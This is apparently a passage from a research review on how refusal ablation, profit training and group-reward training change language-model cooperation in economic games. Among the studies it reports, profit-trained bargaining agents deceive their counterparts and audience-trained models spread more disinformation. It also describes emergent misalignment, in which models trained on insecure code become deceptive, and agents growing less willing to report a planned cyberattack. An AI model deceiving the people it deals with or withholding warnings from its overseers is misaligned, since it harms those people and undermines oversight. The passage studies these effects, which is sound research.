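| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 10% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 4.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
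| Gemma 4B | 0% | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Claude Haiku refused every overt request and Gemma 4B refused none, but subtle pressure lowered their dissent scores by almost the same amount, 2.2 and 2.0 points. Testing only the overt request would have made Haiku seem far more considerate than Gemma. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that two models can both refuse an obvious request and still behave very differently when the same aim looks like ordinary advocacy.

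The seven models' averages are compatible with a link between refusal and considerate conduct. The refusal rate correlates with the dissent score under subtle pressure (about 0.69), as we would expect if both reflected a shared disposition. But it also correlates with the manipulation score (about 0.39), so the models that refused more also tended to produce slightly more manipulative text. With only seven models, either correlation could easily be due to chance. The models that never refused are small, so size could explain part of the pattern.

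Cooperation here differs from cooperation in a social dilemma. The model has no payoff of its own, and under subtle pressure it can be considerate to the other residents only by giving its user less than they asked for. A model could do badly on this test because it is too obedient, and the same obedience could make it cooperate in a game whose instructions ask for teamwork. The study tested no ablated models, so it cannot show how removing refusal would change any particular model's behaviour.

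### The llm-altruism project

The llm-altruism project would test the link more directly. In *Measuring Altruism, Alignment, and Social Welfare in Large Language Model Agents*, Gupta proposes running safeguarded and uncensored models through the same three-part procedure. The research proposal has working software but contains no results.

The first part measures refusal. Models receive harmful requests in several languages from two test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and a separate model judges whether each answer gave real help. In the second part, two copies of a model play a single-round prisoner's dilemma in two versions, one presented as an explicit game and the other as an everyday rivalry with the same incentives. In the last part, many copies of a model live in a society with a shared reserve. Each day, every agent either restrains itself or overuses the reserve, and agents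 begin to die once the reserve collapses.

Gupta predicts that models that comply less with harmful requests will cooperate more and overuse the reserve less. But he also expects some models to refuse harmful requests and still defect, because he considers refusal and cooperation "related but not identical constructs". He also hypothesises that safeguarded models may not always cooperate more than uncensored ones unless the prompt makes the social incentives explicit. These predictions are compatible because a correlation across many models can have exceptions.

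A correlation between models would still be weak evidence about what happens when someone alters one of them. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and cooperates 80% of the time, while model B refuses 60% and cooperates 30% of the time. The model that refuses more also cooperates more, yet removing refusal from both might leave their cooperation rates unchanged, because the difference came from something else in their training. Gupta plans a statistical model that accounts for both model family and safeguard status, which would help, but the relevant comparison for the argument is between variants of the same model.

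Gupta's definition of altruism includes declining harmful requests, alongside cooperating and preserving common goods. A combined altruism score would fall when a model lost its refusals, even if its play didn't change. Gupta treats the combined score as secondary and intends to report each part separately, which avoids the problem as long as readers don't rely on the total.

### What ablation changes besides refusal

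The closest controlled comparison involves stock predictions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares two post-trained models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, with an ablated version of each. All four versions received the same briefings on 60 Warsaw companies over 18 weeks and predicted whether each company's shares would rise or fall. Each version answered five times per company per week, for 5,400 decisions per version and 21,600 in total.

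The original models never refused the task, so refusals cannot explain any difference between the versions. The ablated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The original Qwen model chose a one-week horizon in about 95% of its decisions, and the ablated version in about 55%.

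Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism before collecting the data, which makes that result the most trustworthy. Of his other two main predictions, one failed, and he downgraded the other to exploratory because he finalized its word list too late. None of the four versions showed any skill at predicting prices.

Ablation shifted a stable tendency in these models and added little randomness. When Fafuła repeated the same question, each of the four versions gave unanimous answers 91 to 95% of the time. Both ablated versions also kept to the required answer format. The ablated Gemma model named a concrete event that would change its mind in 85% of cases, compared with 95% for the original, but the two Qwen versions scored the same on every check of instruction-following. These checks don't measure whether ablation harms the ability to work out the consequences of a payoff table.

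A shift towards optimism could change how a model plays without making it kinder or more selfish. In the assurance game described earlier, a selfish player should join the project if it thinks the chance that enough others will join is above 83%. If the original model puts the chance at 80% and the ablated version puts it at 87%, only the ablated version joins. The same optimism makes no difference to a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma played once, so a study that used only the assurance game could mistake optimism for greater cooperativeness. Nobody has tested whether optimism about share prices carries over to beliefs about partners.

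Fafuła's experiment also shows how easily technical differences between models can distort a comparison. The ablated Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded every result from that version and ran it again with the correct template. In an earlier pilot, he had used models compressed with different software, and the main finding disappeared when he repeated the work with uncompressed models.

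### When the label does not match the model

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared four small open models with publicly available ablated versions. On one set of harmful requests, ablation reduced Qwen2.5-3B's refusals from 96% to 6%. The ablated Llama-3.2-3B still refused 79% of the requests, down from 98%, and the ablated Gemma3-4B still refused 75%. If either of these last two ablated models cooperated in a game as much as its original, that would be weak evidence about the effect of removing refusal, because the model still refused most of the harmful requests.

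Yu and colleagues found that giving an ordinary safety-tuned model access to Wikipedia or the web also made it refuse less. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B refused 80% of biased requests by itself and 45 to 50% as an agent with search tools. Its ablated version refused 74% without tools. Experiments with tool-using agents therefore need to measure refusal with the tools available, since figures from plain chat may not apply.

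Leaving harmlessness out of training can also have little effect, and the trained model can still end up safer than the original. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly released model, to follow a written set of character rules. In one version, they removed the rule about avoiding harm and the matching criteria for scoring answers. On harmful requests rewritten as mathematics, this version answered harmfully at most 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the version with the rule and 8.1% for the original model.

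Earlier safety training probably explains part of this, since gpt-oss-20b already declined most such requests. The remaining rules may also have encouraged a generally decent character. Either way, we can't conclude that a model lacks harmlessness just because its developer left it out of one training stage.

A helpful-only model that has lost its harmlessness training may also be more helpful than the safety-tuned version, which makes the two harder to compare. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across all the training set-ups tested on agents, with one accounting for 77% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.77). Even training for both at once only moved the agents to another point on the same trade-off line. A more helpful agent may therefore defect more only because it follows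 a stated payoff goal more closely, as may a post-trained model compared with its base version.

### A clean experiment

A clean test would compare a safety-tuned model's play with that of altered copies of the same model. The experimenters would need to confirm that each copy runs on the same software, with the same numerical precision and prompt, and measure each copy's refusal rate before any games begin.

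An ablated copy has lost a feature, but its weights have also been edited, and either change could affect its behaviour. To separate the two effects, experimenters need a control copy with an edit of the same size in a random direction. If both copies cooperate 10 points less than the original, the drop probably comes from editing in general. But a random edit may have no effect, because the model may not use that direction. A second control could therefore disable a feature that the model uses but that is unrelated to refusal, such as one linked to a neutral topic.

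Adding a copy trained without safety data gives a fuller set of predictions:

| What is true | Refusal-ablated copy | Random-edit copy | Copy trained without safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and cooperation share a disposition, and ablation removes it | Cooperates less | No change | Cooperates less |
| Safety training taught cooperation, but ablation leaves it in place | No change | No change | Cooperates less |
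| Safety training did not affect cooperation | No change | No change | No change |
| Editing weights disrupts play, and safety training did not affect it | Changes | Changes similarly | No change |

Yoon and colleagues trained a matched pair of small models that would suit this test. An experimenter could have both models play the games and also ablate the one with safety training.

**A capability check** should test the skills that the games require. Before playing, each copy could answer questions about the payoffs, such as how many points it would get if it defected and its partner cooperated. It could also play against a programmed opponent that defects in every round, where continued cooperation would suggest that the model had lost track of the game. A task with no other player would show whether ablation changes how a model handles numbers or risk. As a precedent, *Understanding the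 Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model towards generosity and then ran placebo tests to check that the steering had not merely shifted its numerical answers in general.

Neutral labels, such as the "Circle" and "Square" that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used, matter even more here than in other comparisons. Ablation might make a model more likely to produce words with negative connotations, such as "Defect", without changing its willingness to give up points for a partner. Running the games with both neutral and loaded labels would show how much of any change comes from the words.

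**The choice of partners** can turn a tiny difference into a large one. Suppose the original model plays perfect tit-for-tat and ablation makes it choose the wrong move 1% of the time. Over 50 rounds, its expected cooperation rate depends heavily on whom it meets:

| Partner of the ablated copy | Its cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| A player that always cooperates | 99% |
| The original model | 89% |
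| Another ablated copy | 81% |

Against a constant cooperator, each mistake loses one round of cooperation. Between two tit-for-tat players, a single mistake makes them take turns defecting until another mistake happens to end the cycle. An experimenter who used only self-play would see cooperation fall from 100% to 81% and might conclude that the model had become much more selfish, when it had only begun to make occasional mistakes. Gupta suggests pairing safeguarded and uncensored models to find out whether cooperation survives in a mixed population. Kumar and colleagues' group design, with one altered agent among four others, would extend this test to shared resources.

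The experiment would also need many more runs than most studies in this field have used. With n independent games for each of two versions, and a standard deviation of σ between games, the standard error of the difference in cooperation rates is

σ · √(2/n)

If σ were 39 points, as it was for Llama-3-8B in the unnamed task, five runs per version would give a standard error of about 25 points for the difference between versions, so even a large effect could go undetected. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 122 runs per version. Liu and colleagues calculate each difference within a model family before averaging across families, and an ablation study should do the same. Fafuła's two models moved in opposite directions on confidence, which an average would have hidden.

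## Agents trained further towards profit or competitive success

Training a model to make money gives it a new goal, unlike removing its refusals, which only takes away a restraint. At least at first, the profit training also leaves the model's earlier training in place. Either change could make an agent treat other players worse, but only profit training rewards it for finding the move that earns the most. An agent whose refusals were removed would need to have that skill already, and some reason to use it.

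Training an agent towards a new goal can override its safety training without erasing it. Suppose a safety-tuned sales agent misdescribes its product in 1% of its pitches, and a misleading pitch earns 1 more in reward than an accurate one. By the formula for reward training given earlier, with β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a misleading pitch by about 7.4, which raises the rate to about 7%. This training includes no requests for malware, so the calculation gives no reason to expect a change in how the agent answers them. But the same weights produce those answers and the pitches, so training on pitches may change both. Researchers therefore have to test whether the agent still refuses harmful requests after the training, as well as testing its strategic behaviour.

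### GPT-4o trained to maximize its own payoff

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to turn GPT-4o into a self-interested maximizer. Their utility function, which gives each strategy a value, is the maximizer's formula from earlier applied to whole strategies:

u(x, ŷ) = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ)

Here x is the agent's strategy, ŷ stands for its beliefs about the other player, and the sum runs over every possible course of play ζ. The term η is the probability of ζ, and π is the number of points the agent would get from it.

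The researchers then generated 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas as training examples. In these games, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each example had different payoffs and ended with a worked calculation of the best strategy. For these calculations, the researchers assumed that 33% of opponents cooperate when they move first, 28% cooperate in response to cooperation and 11% cooperate in response to defection. These figures match what people in an earlier experiment expected of one another.

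In one example, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The second player should always defect, because 90 beats 81 and 38 beats 34. The first player has to weigh the likely replies:

cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

A selfish first player therefore cooperates here, because the chance of a cooperative reply is worth the risk.

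Lu and colleagues tested the trained agent in this game and in simplified trust and ultimatum games, which the training had not included. The trustee in the trust game could return a fixed amount or keep everything, and the proposer in the ultimatum game could offer an equal or an unequal split. Each game had six versions with different payoffs. The table gives the average rates, alongside those of 112 people from the earlier experiment.

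| Decision | People | Original GPT-4o | Payoff-trained GPT-4o | A maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | Depends on beliefs |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | Never |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | Never |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | Depends on beliefs |
| Trust game: return money | 33% | 95% | 55% | Never |
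| Ultimatum game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | Depends on beliefs |
| Ultimatum game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | Always |

The largest change came when the agent played second in the prisoner's dilemma. After training on just 400 examples, it stopped returning cooperation. Fine-tuning alone did not cause this, since a second version of GPT-4o, trained to give half the weight to what would happen if everyone used the same strategy as it did, still returned cooperation 89% of the time.

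However, the payoff-trained agent always cooperated as first player, even when its own stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more. In one version of the game, each player got 45 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected, while a lone defector got 90 and a lone cooperator 10. The agent expected the other player to cooperate about half the time, whether or not it cooperated itself. Given those beliefs, its expected score was 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of training examples caused this behaviour. They had favoured cases in which a selfish player chooses differently from other types of player, and in many of those the selfish first player cooperates. The agent may have learned to cooperate without learning to work out when cooperating earns more.

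It did no better in the unfamiliar games. As trustee, it returned money more often when keeping everything paid 90 points than when it paid 80, the opposite of what a selfish player would do. As responder in the ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejection left it with only 10. The original GPT-4o accepted 54% of those offers, so the training made the agent worse at maximizing its payoff in this role. Its equal offers as proposer were at least consistent with its expectation that others would reject most unequal splits, although people accepted 91% of such splits.

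Lu and colleagues also fitted a broader utility function to the agent's choices, which included a weight for guilt at earning more than the other player. Training lowered this weight from 0.61 to 0.22, close to the estimate of 0.24 for people. An agent that only maximized its own payoff would have a weight of zero.

GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when the prompt described it as purely self-interested, unlike the commercial models that Huynh and colleagues assigned a selfish personality. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two small models trained to reason step by step, played almost exactly as a payoff maximizer should, without any payoff training. They almost never cooperated in any of the games, but they did accept unequal splits. OpenAI released both with their safety training intact, so an agent can play with consistent self-interest without losing its safety training or being trained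 on a profit goal. Training in step-by-step reasoning is a likely cause, though these models also differ from GPT-4o in other ways.

### When cooperation hurts customers

In a further experiment, two copies of the same model ran competing firms and set prices in three 300-round runs for each prompt. Together, the firms earn about 45 per round if both charge the competitive price of 1.47, and about 67 if both charge the monopoly price of 1.93. A firm can gain for a while by undercutting its rival, so the two face a social dilemma in which high prices are the cooperative outcome for the firms.

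When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the original GPT-4o charged the highest prices, close to the monopoly level. The payoff-trained agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. When the prompt stressed competition, the payoff-trained agents' prices were scattered around the competitive level, while GPT-4o's stayed somewhat above it.

The more cooperative model was therefore worse for customers, who are not players in the game, so its restraint towards a rival firm does not show consideration for people in general. The exact prices deserve little weight because there were only three runs per condition, but the point that cooperation benefited the firms rather than their customers doesn't depend on them.

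### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small post-trained models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. They then trained the model to produce the version the majority preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

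The gains were modest. Qwen's best result came after training with comments, when its posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time. Real people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

To measure harm, El and Zou used five probes. In each, GPT-4o read the source and the finished message and judged whether the message had one particular fault, such as a claim that misrepresented the product. The researchers checked each probe against human labels on 20 examples. Four of the probes agreed with the labels on 18 examples, and the one for unsafe encouragement agreed on 16. These are the percentages of messages with each fault before and after training with comments:

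| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The faults became more common after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and probe. In the tenth, Llama's posts contained less disinformation. Some of the increases are large only in relative terms. The paper's largest increase was 189%, for disinformation in Qwen's posts, but the number of posts containing it rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40%, from about 9 pitches to 13.

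The pattern was also less regular when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

A fault can occur without any intention to deceive. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the news article gave at least 78. The audience saw only the messages and could not check them against the source. If a model sometimes embellishes by accident, such an audience will favour the more attractive embellishments, and training will make them more common even if the model never plans to deceive. The experiment also compares each trained model only with its starting point,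 not with a copy trained on randomly chosen messages, so fine-tuning itself could account for part of the rise.

These results show that rewarding success can reduce honesty in small models that have already had ordinary post-training. The results don't show whether the models' refusals changed, or how the models would divide points with another player.

### Bargaining for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closer to a game with two interested parties. As in GLEE's price negotiation, a buyer and a seller each have a limit, which is what the good is worth to them. In every round, both send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. The gap between the limits is the surplus, and each side earns its share of it. In some conditions both agents know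 both limits, while in others one or both know only the range the other's limit is drawn from.

GPT-5.2 rated how honest each informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful even against its own interest. Five off-the-shelf models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, mostly scored between 1 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side. A score of 1 means the agent made misleading claims without technically lying, so ordinary safety training had evidently not made these models candid negotiators.

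The misleading claims were not profitable either. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 29% of the surplus as the seller and 70% as the uninformed buyer. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices, and the informed agents conceded.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to bargain, using two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no separate reward for deceiving the other side. They trained the agent in one role with an untrained partner, and only the trained agent knew both sides' limits. They compared trained and untrained agents on about 320 negotiations with the same items and limits.

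| Trained agent | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Change in its earnings | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer (GRPO) | 0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer (CISPO) | 0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller (GRPO) | 0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller (CISPO) | 0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

All four agents earned more and became less honest. The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. Buyers had earned 63% of the surplus when dealing with the untrained seller. With the trained one they made a small loss on average, even though they could have refused the deal and bought at their limit elsewhere.

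When conditions changed so that neither side knew the other's limit, the same seller still got higher prices than the untrained seller, but its average earnings fell by 28% of the surplus because its higher demands lost it too many deals. For example, a seller who gets 95% of the surplus in half of its negotiations and nothing in the rest averages 47.5%, and so earns less than one who gets 60% every time. The training seems to have taught this agent more about pushing for high prices than about judging how hard to push.

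Training one set of weights to play both roles had a similar effect. Sellers gained at the buyers' expense, and the agents closed fewer deals. In the condition where only the buyer knew both price limits, CISPO training reduced total gains from 90% to 83% of what was available. In one negotiation over 5 kg of salt, the buyer agreed to pay $6.50, although its limit was $6.17 and it had received the same profit training as the seller.

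Some of the measured decline in honesty may reflect greedier offers rather than more false statements. In the salt negotiation, the trained and untrained sellers' first messages similarly described a fair price that would benefit both sides. Only the price differed, with the trained seller asking for $7.00 and the untrained seller $5.50. The judge nevertheless rated the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained seller 2.

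Miceli-Barone and colleagues used one small model, switched off its step-by-step reasoning and did not test whether it still refused harmful requests. In this setup, training for profit pushed the agent's behaviour strongly and predictably towards its own gain. Ablation alone has not yet been shown to do this. But neither this training nor that of Lu and colleagues produced an agent that reliably found its best move in situations it had not trained on.

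### Whether harmful training spreads to other conduct

Training on a narrow objective could also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security lesson, so the code alone can't explain it. One explanation is that the models learned to act as the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's work.

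Showing emergent misalignment in Betley and colleagues' sense requires testing models on tasks unrelated to their training. El and Zou use the term for their own results, but they found the faults in the same kinds of message that they had trained the models to write. The bargaining study also measured honesty only in bargaining.

Lu and colleagues ran tests of that kind and found no harmful spread. After fine-tuning on the 400 games, GPT-4o resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers much better than before. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Their summary of these results does not separate the selfish agent from the moral one, so the improvement may differ between the two. Still, the finding fits the explanation above, because calculating one's best move in a game betrays no one, and nothing in the examples casts the assistant as malicious.

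No one appears to have published an experiment testing an emergently misaligned model in a standard economic game. The closest experiment is probably the trust game that Kumar and colleagues ran with their antisocial copies of Qwen3-32B, but they trained those copies on documents about exploitative users, not on harmful conduct by the model.

Such an experiment would need a game in which selfish and spiteful players act differently, since both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a player could be allowed to give up 1 point to destroy 3 of its partner's. A player that maximizes only its own points would never do this, but a spiteful player that values each of its partner's points at −0.5 would, because it gains 1.5 from the damage and loses only 1. If the misaligned model gave up its own points to do harm, it would be wrong to call it self-interested.

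### A model trained for its group

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, with one copy acting as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. The copies share the same weights, and the training rewards all of them for the organisation's result without estimating what each one contributed. This reward looks like the opposite of private profit. The researchers saved checkpoints during training and ran them through games that were not part of it.

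Cooperation did not increase steadily as the model was trained on a group reward. In a public goods game, contributions rose from about half of the players' points at step 50 to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150, and recovered to between 50% and 53% by the end, at steps 186 to 200. Players at every checkpoint gave generously at first, but at the later checkpoints they gave less and less as the game went on. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round in 71% of runs, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% at every checkpoint.

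Refusal did not change along with cooperation. At least 99% of agents in one scenario refused to sign a falsified safety report at every checkpoint, and in 300 runs of another, no agent took control from a human committee. These results are unusually direct evidence that refusal and cooperation can change separately, because they track one model during its training. Refusal scores were near their maximum throughout, so the tests could have missed a small decline. Agents did, however, become less willing to alert people. The share of runs in which an agent reported a planned cyberattack to the evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero by step 186.

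### What defection says about motives

Either growing selfishness or conditional cooperation could explain the fall in contributions. An agent that maximizes its own payoff would contribute to avoid punishment and stop when nobody could punish it. A conditional cooperator might also contribute under the threat of punishment, because the threat would reassure it that others will keep contributing. Without that threat, it might give at first and then stop when others give less.

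The agents' written reasoning gives some further evidence, mostly from a stag hunt, a version of the assurance game. Each of eight players could take a guaranteed 4 tokens (a hare) or join a hunt that brought a larger reward if at least six players joined. The share who joined fell from 98% to 56% over training. Explicitly self-interested language did not become more common. It appeared in the reasoning of 30% of agents at step 50 and 18 to 25% at the last checkpoints, a difference that could be due to chance. However, mentions of the safety of the guaranteed tokens rose from 84% to at least 96%. For the public goods game, Zarov and colleagues report only that self-interested language did not increase, without giving figures.

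In one group at step 180, only four players had joined the first hunt, and an agent decided that trying again was too risky. That was a reasonable judgement. If each of the other seven players joins with a probability of one half, the chance that at least five of them do is

(21 + 7 + 1) / 128 ≈ 23%

Joining would then be worthwhile only if the reward exceeded about 17.7 tokens. An agent that wanted the whole group to do well could also take the hare, because joining would probably achieve nothing.

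However, a lack of selfish language does not prove goodwill. An agent that prefers a guaranteed 4 tokens is still talking about its own payoff, so its caution is hard to distinguish from self-interest. The reasoning a model writes may also leave out whatever drove its choice.

The results of the other games are harder to explain by growing selfishness alone. In a shared fishery, agents at every checkpoint asked for close to the sustainable amount, and the stock never collapsed. At every checkpoint, some agents in a scenario with too little air for the whole crew sacrificed themselves so that the others could live. In a contest between two teams, agents spent 56% of their tokens on harming the other side at step 50, but only 10 to 12% by the end of training. They kept more for themselves and gave more to their own team instead. The model became less cooperative in another game over the same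 period.

Asking agents what they expect other players to do would help to separate the motives. Lu and colleagues had their agents state this along with their choices. Researchers could do the same with Avalon's agents and check whether they keep their points in a last round without punishment even when they expect the others to contribute, which only selfish agents should do.

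## Why safety-tuned models differ so much from one another

Any study of an altered model needs a safety-tuned model for comparison, but safety-tuned models differ widely in how much they cooperate. Affonso had 25 models play 38 games, each model with whatever safety training its developer had chosen. Ten of the games measured cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group problems. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

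### How much the developer explains

| Developer | Models | Least cooperative | Most cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning, 39.3% | Claude Opus 4.6, 71.5% |
| OpenAI | 8 | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% | GPT-4.1, 53.7% |
| Google | 6 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | DeepSeek V3, 31.0% | DeepSeek R1, 36.6% |
| Alibaba | 1 | Qwen 3.5 Flash, 49.4% | |
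| Mistral | 1 | Ministral 14B, 37.5% | |
| Meta | 1 | LLaMA 3.3 70B, 19.9% | |

A model's developer helps predict how often it cooperates, but the published rates don't support Affonso's claim that the developer is the dominant predictor. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation rates, so most of the variance is between models from the same company. The rates for OpenAI's models span 52 points, while the Claude and GPT averages are about 31 points apart.

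Affonso also compared the words the models used to explain their moves, and only Anthropic's models formed a recognisable group. Models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart in wording as models from the same developer, but this ratio fell to 1.0 when he left out Anthropic's models.

Even within that group, the four larger Claude models cooperated 69 to 72% of the time and the two versions of Haiku about 40%. Affonso suggests that cooperation grows with a model's capacity. But the larger models met only programmed opponents, once per game and opponent, while Haiku also played copies of itself and 15 other models. As a result, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds and Haiku's in only 50%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection, so with Opus's mix of partner moves its rate would be

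0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

The same calculation gives 68% for Opus, which leaves a gap of 17 points instead of 32. The correction may go too far, because a cooperative player also leads opponents such as tit-for-tat to cooperate more. The correction makes almost no difference to GPT-5 Nano, which would still cooperate only about 2% of the time.

Cooperation also changes from one release to the next. In OpenAI's small "Mini" models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. All six models faced the same range of opponents. Defection slightly less than doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, from about 50% to 94%. Affonso misreads these figures when he warns that a company making that upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The decline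 in cooperation isn't uniform across OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may resemble one another because the company trains them with "constitutional AI", which uses feedback based on written principles. He acknowledges that he cannot identify the cause from his data. The two Haiku models presumably had similar training but cooperated much less than the larger models, even after the correction above.

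### Similar skill, different cooperation

The models were much more alike in games that test skill or coordination than in games that test cooperation. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers tasks such as the beauty contest. For cooperation, it was about 0.52, calculated from the published rates. In auctions and other competitive games, the models' scores on a competitiveness index ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38.

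Affonso infers that the models learned strategic skill from similar pretraining data and got their different levels of cooperation from post-training. This is plausible, but he tested no base models. The models may also differ less in coordination than in cooperation partly because of how each is measured. Two players who choose at random between two options match half the time, so coordination rates have less room to vary than cooperation rates. Still, the models' similar coordination rates make it less likely that GPT-5 Nano defects simply because it cannot follow a game.

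A model's rank also depends on which kind of cooperation the game tests. LLaMA 3.3 70B is near the bottom of the cooperation table, but its trust score of 0.59 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was slightly above the Claude models' average. Willingness to share in a bargain seems to be separate too, since Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when dividing a sum.

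### The same models in a single round

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found far less cooperation among six model set-ups playing single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. All the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

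The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what everyone gets if all players defect and 100% is what everyone gets if all cooperate.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round, nothing added | 7% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with their past moves visible | 32% |
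| The same, with their past partners' records also visible | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

A contract changes the payoffs. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes any defector give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating earns the 2 points the defector gives up, while defecting earns only 1 because the two transfers cancel out. A selfish player should therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

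A mediator makes moves for any player who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates when both players delegate and defects when only one does. A player who delegates alone gets the same payoff as from defecting, and if both delegate, each gets 2 points, so delegating is never worse than defecting. In CoopEval, the models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what happens when users move to whichever models earn more. Average payoffs rose to at least 99% of the cooperative level with repeated rounds, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without any of these. The models mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoffs and strategic equilibrium, so this cooperation doesn't depend on goodwill. A model without safety training might cooperate just as well if it understood the rules.

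CoopEval seems to contradict Affonso's results, and the choice of models cannot explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash took part in both studies. They cooperated 69% and 57% of the time in Affonso's games but almost never in CoopEval's single rounds. The two studies differ in other ways:

| | Affonso | Tewolde and colleagues, nothing added |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Usually ten, announced in advance | One |
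| Stated goal | None in the standard prompt | Maximize your own total points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5's partners | Programmed strategies | The tested models |
| Answer | One option | A probability for each option |

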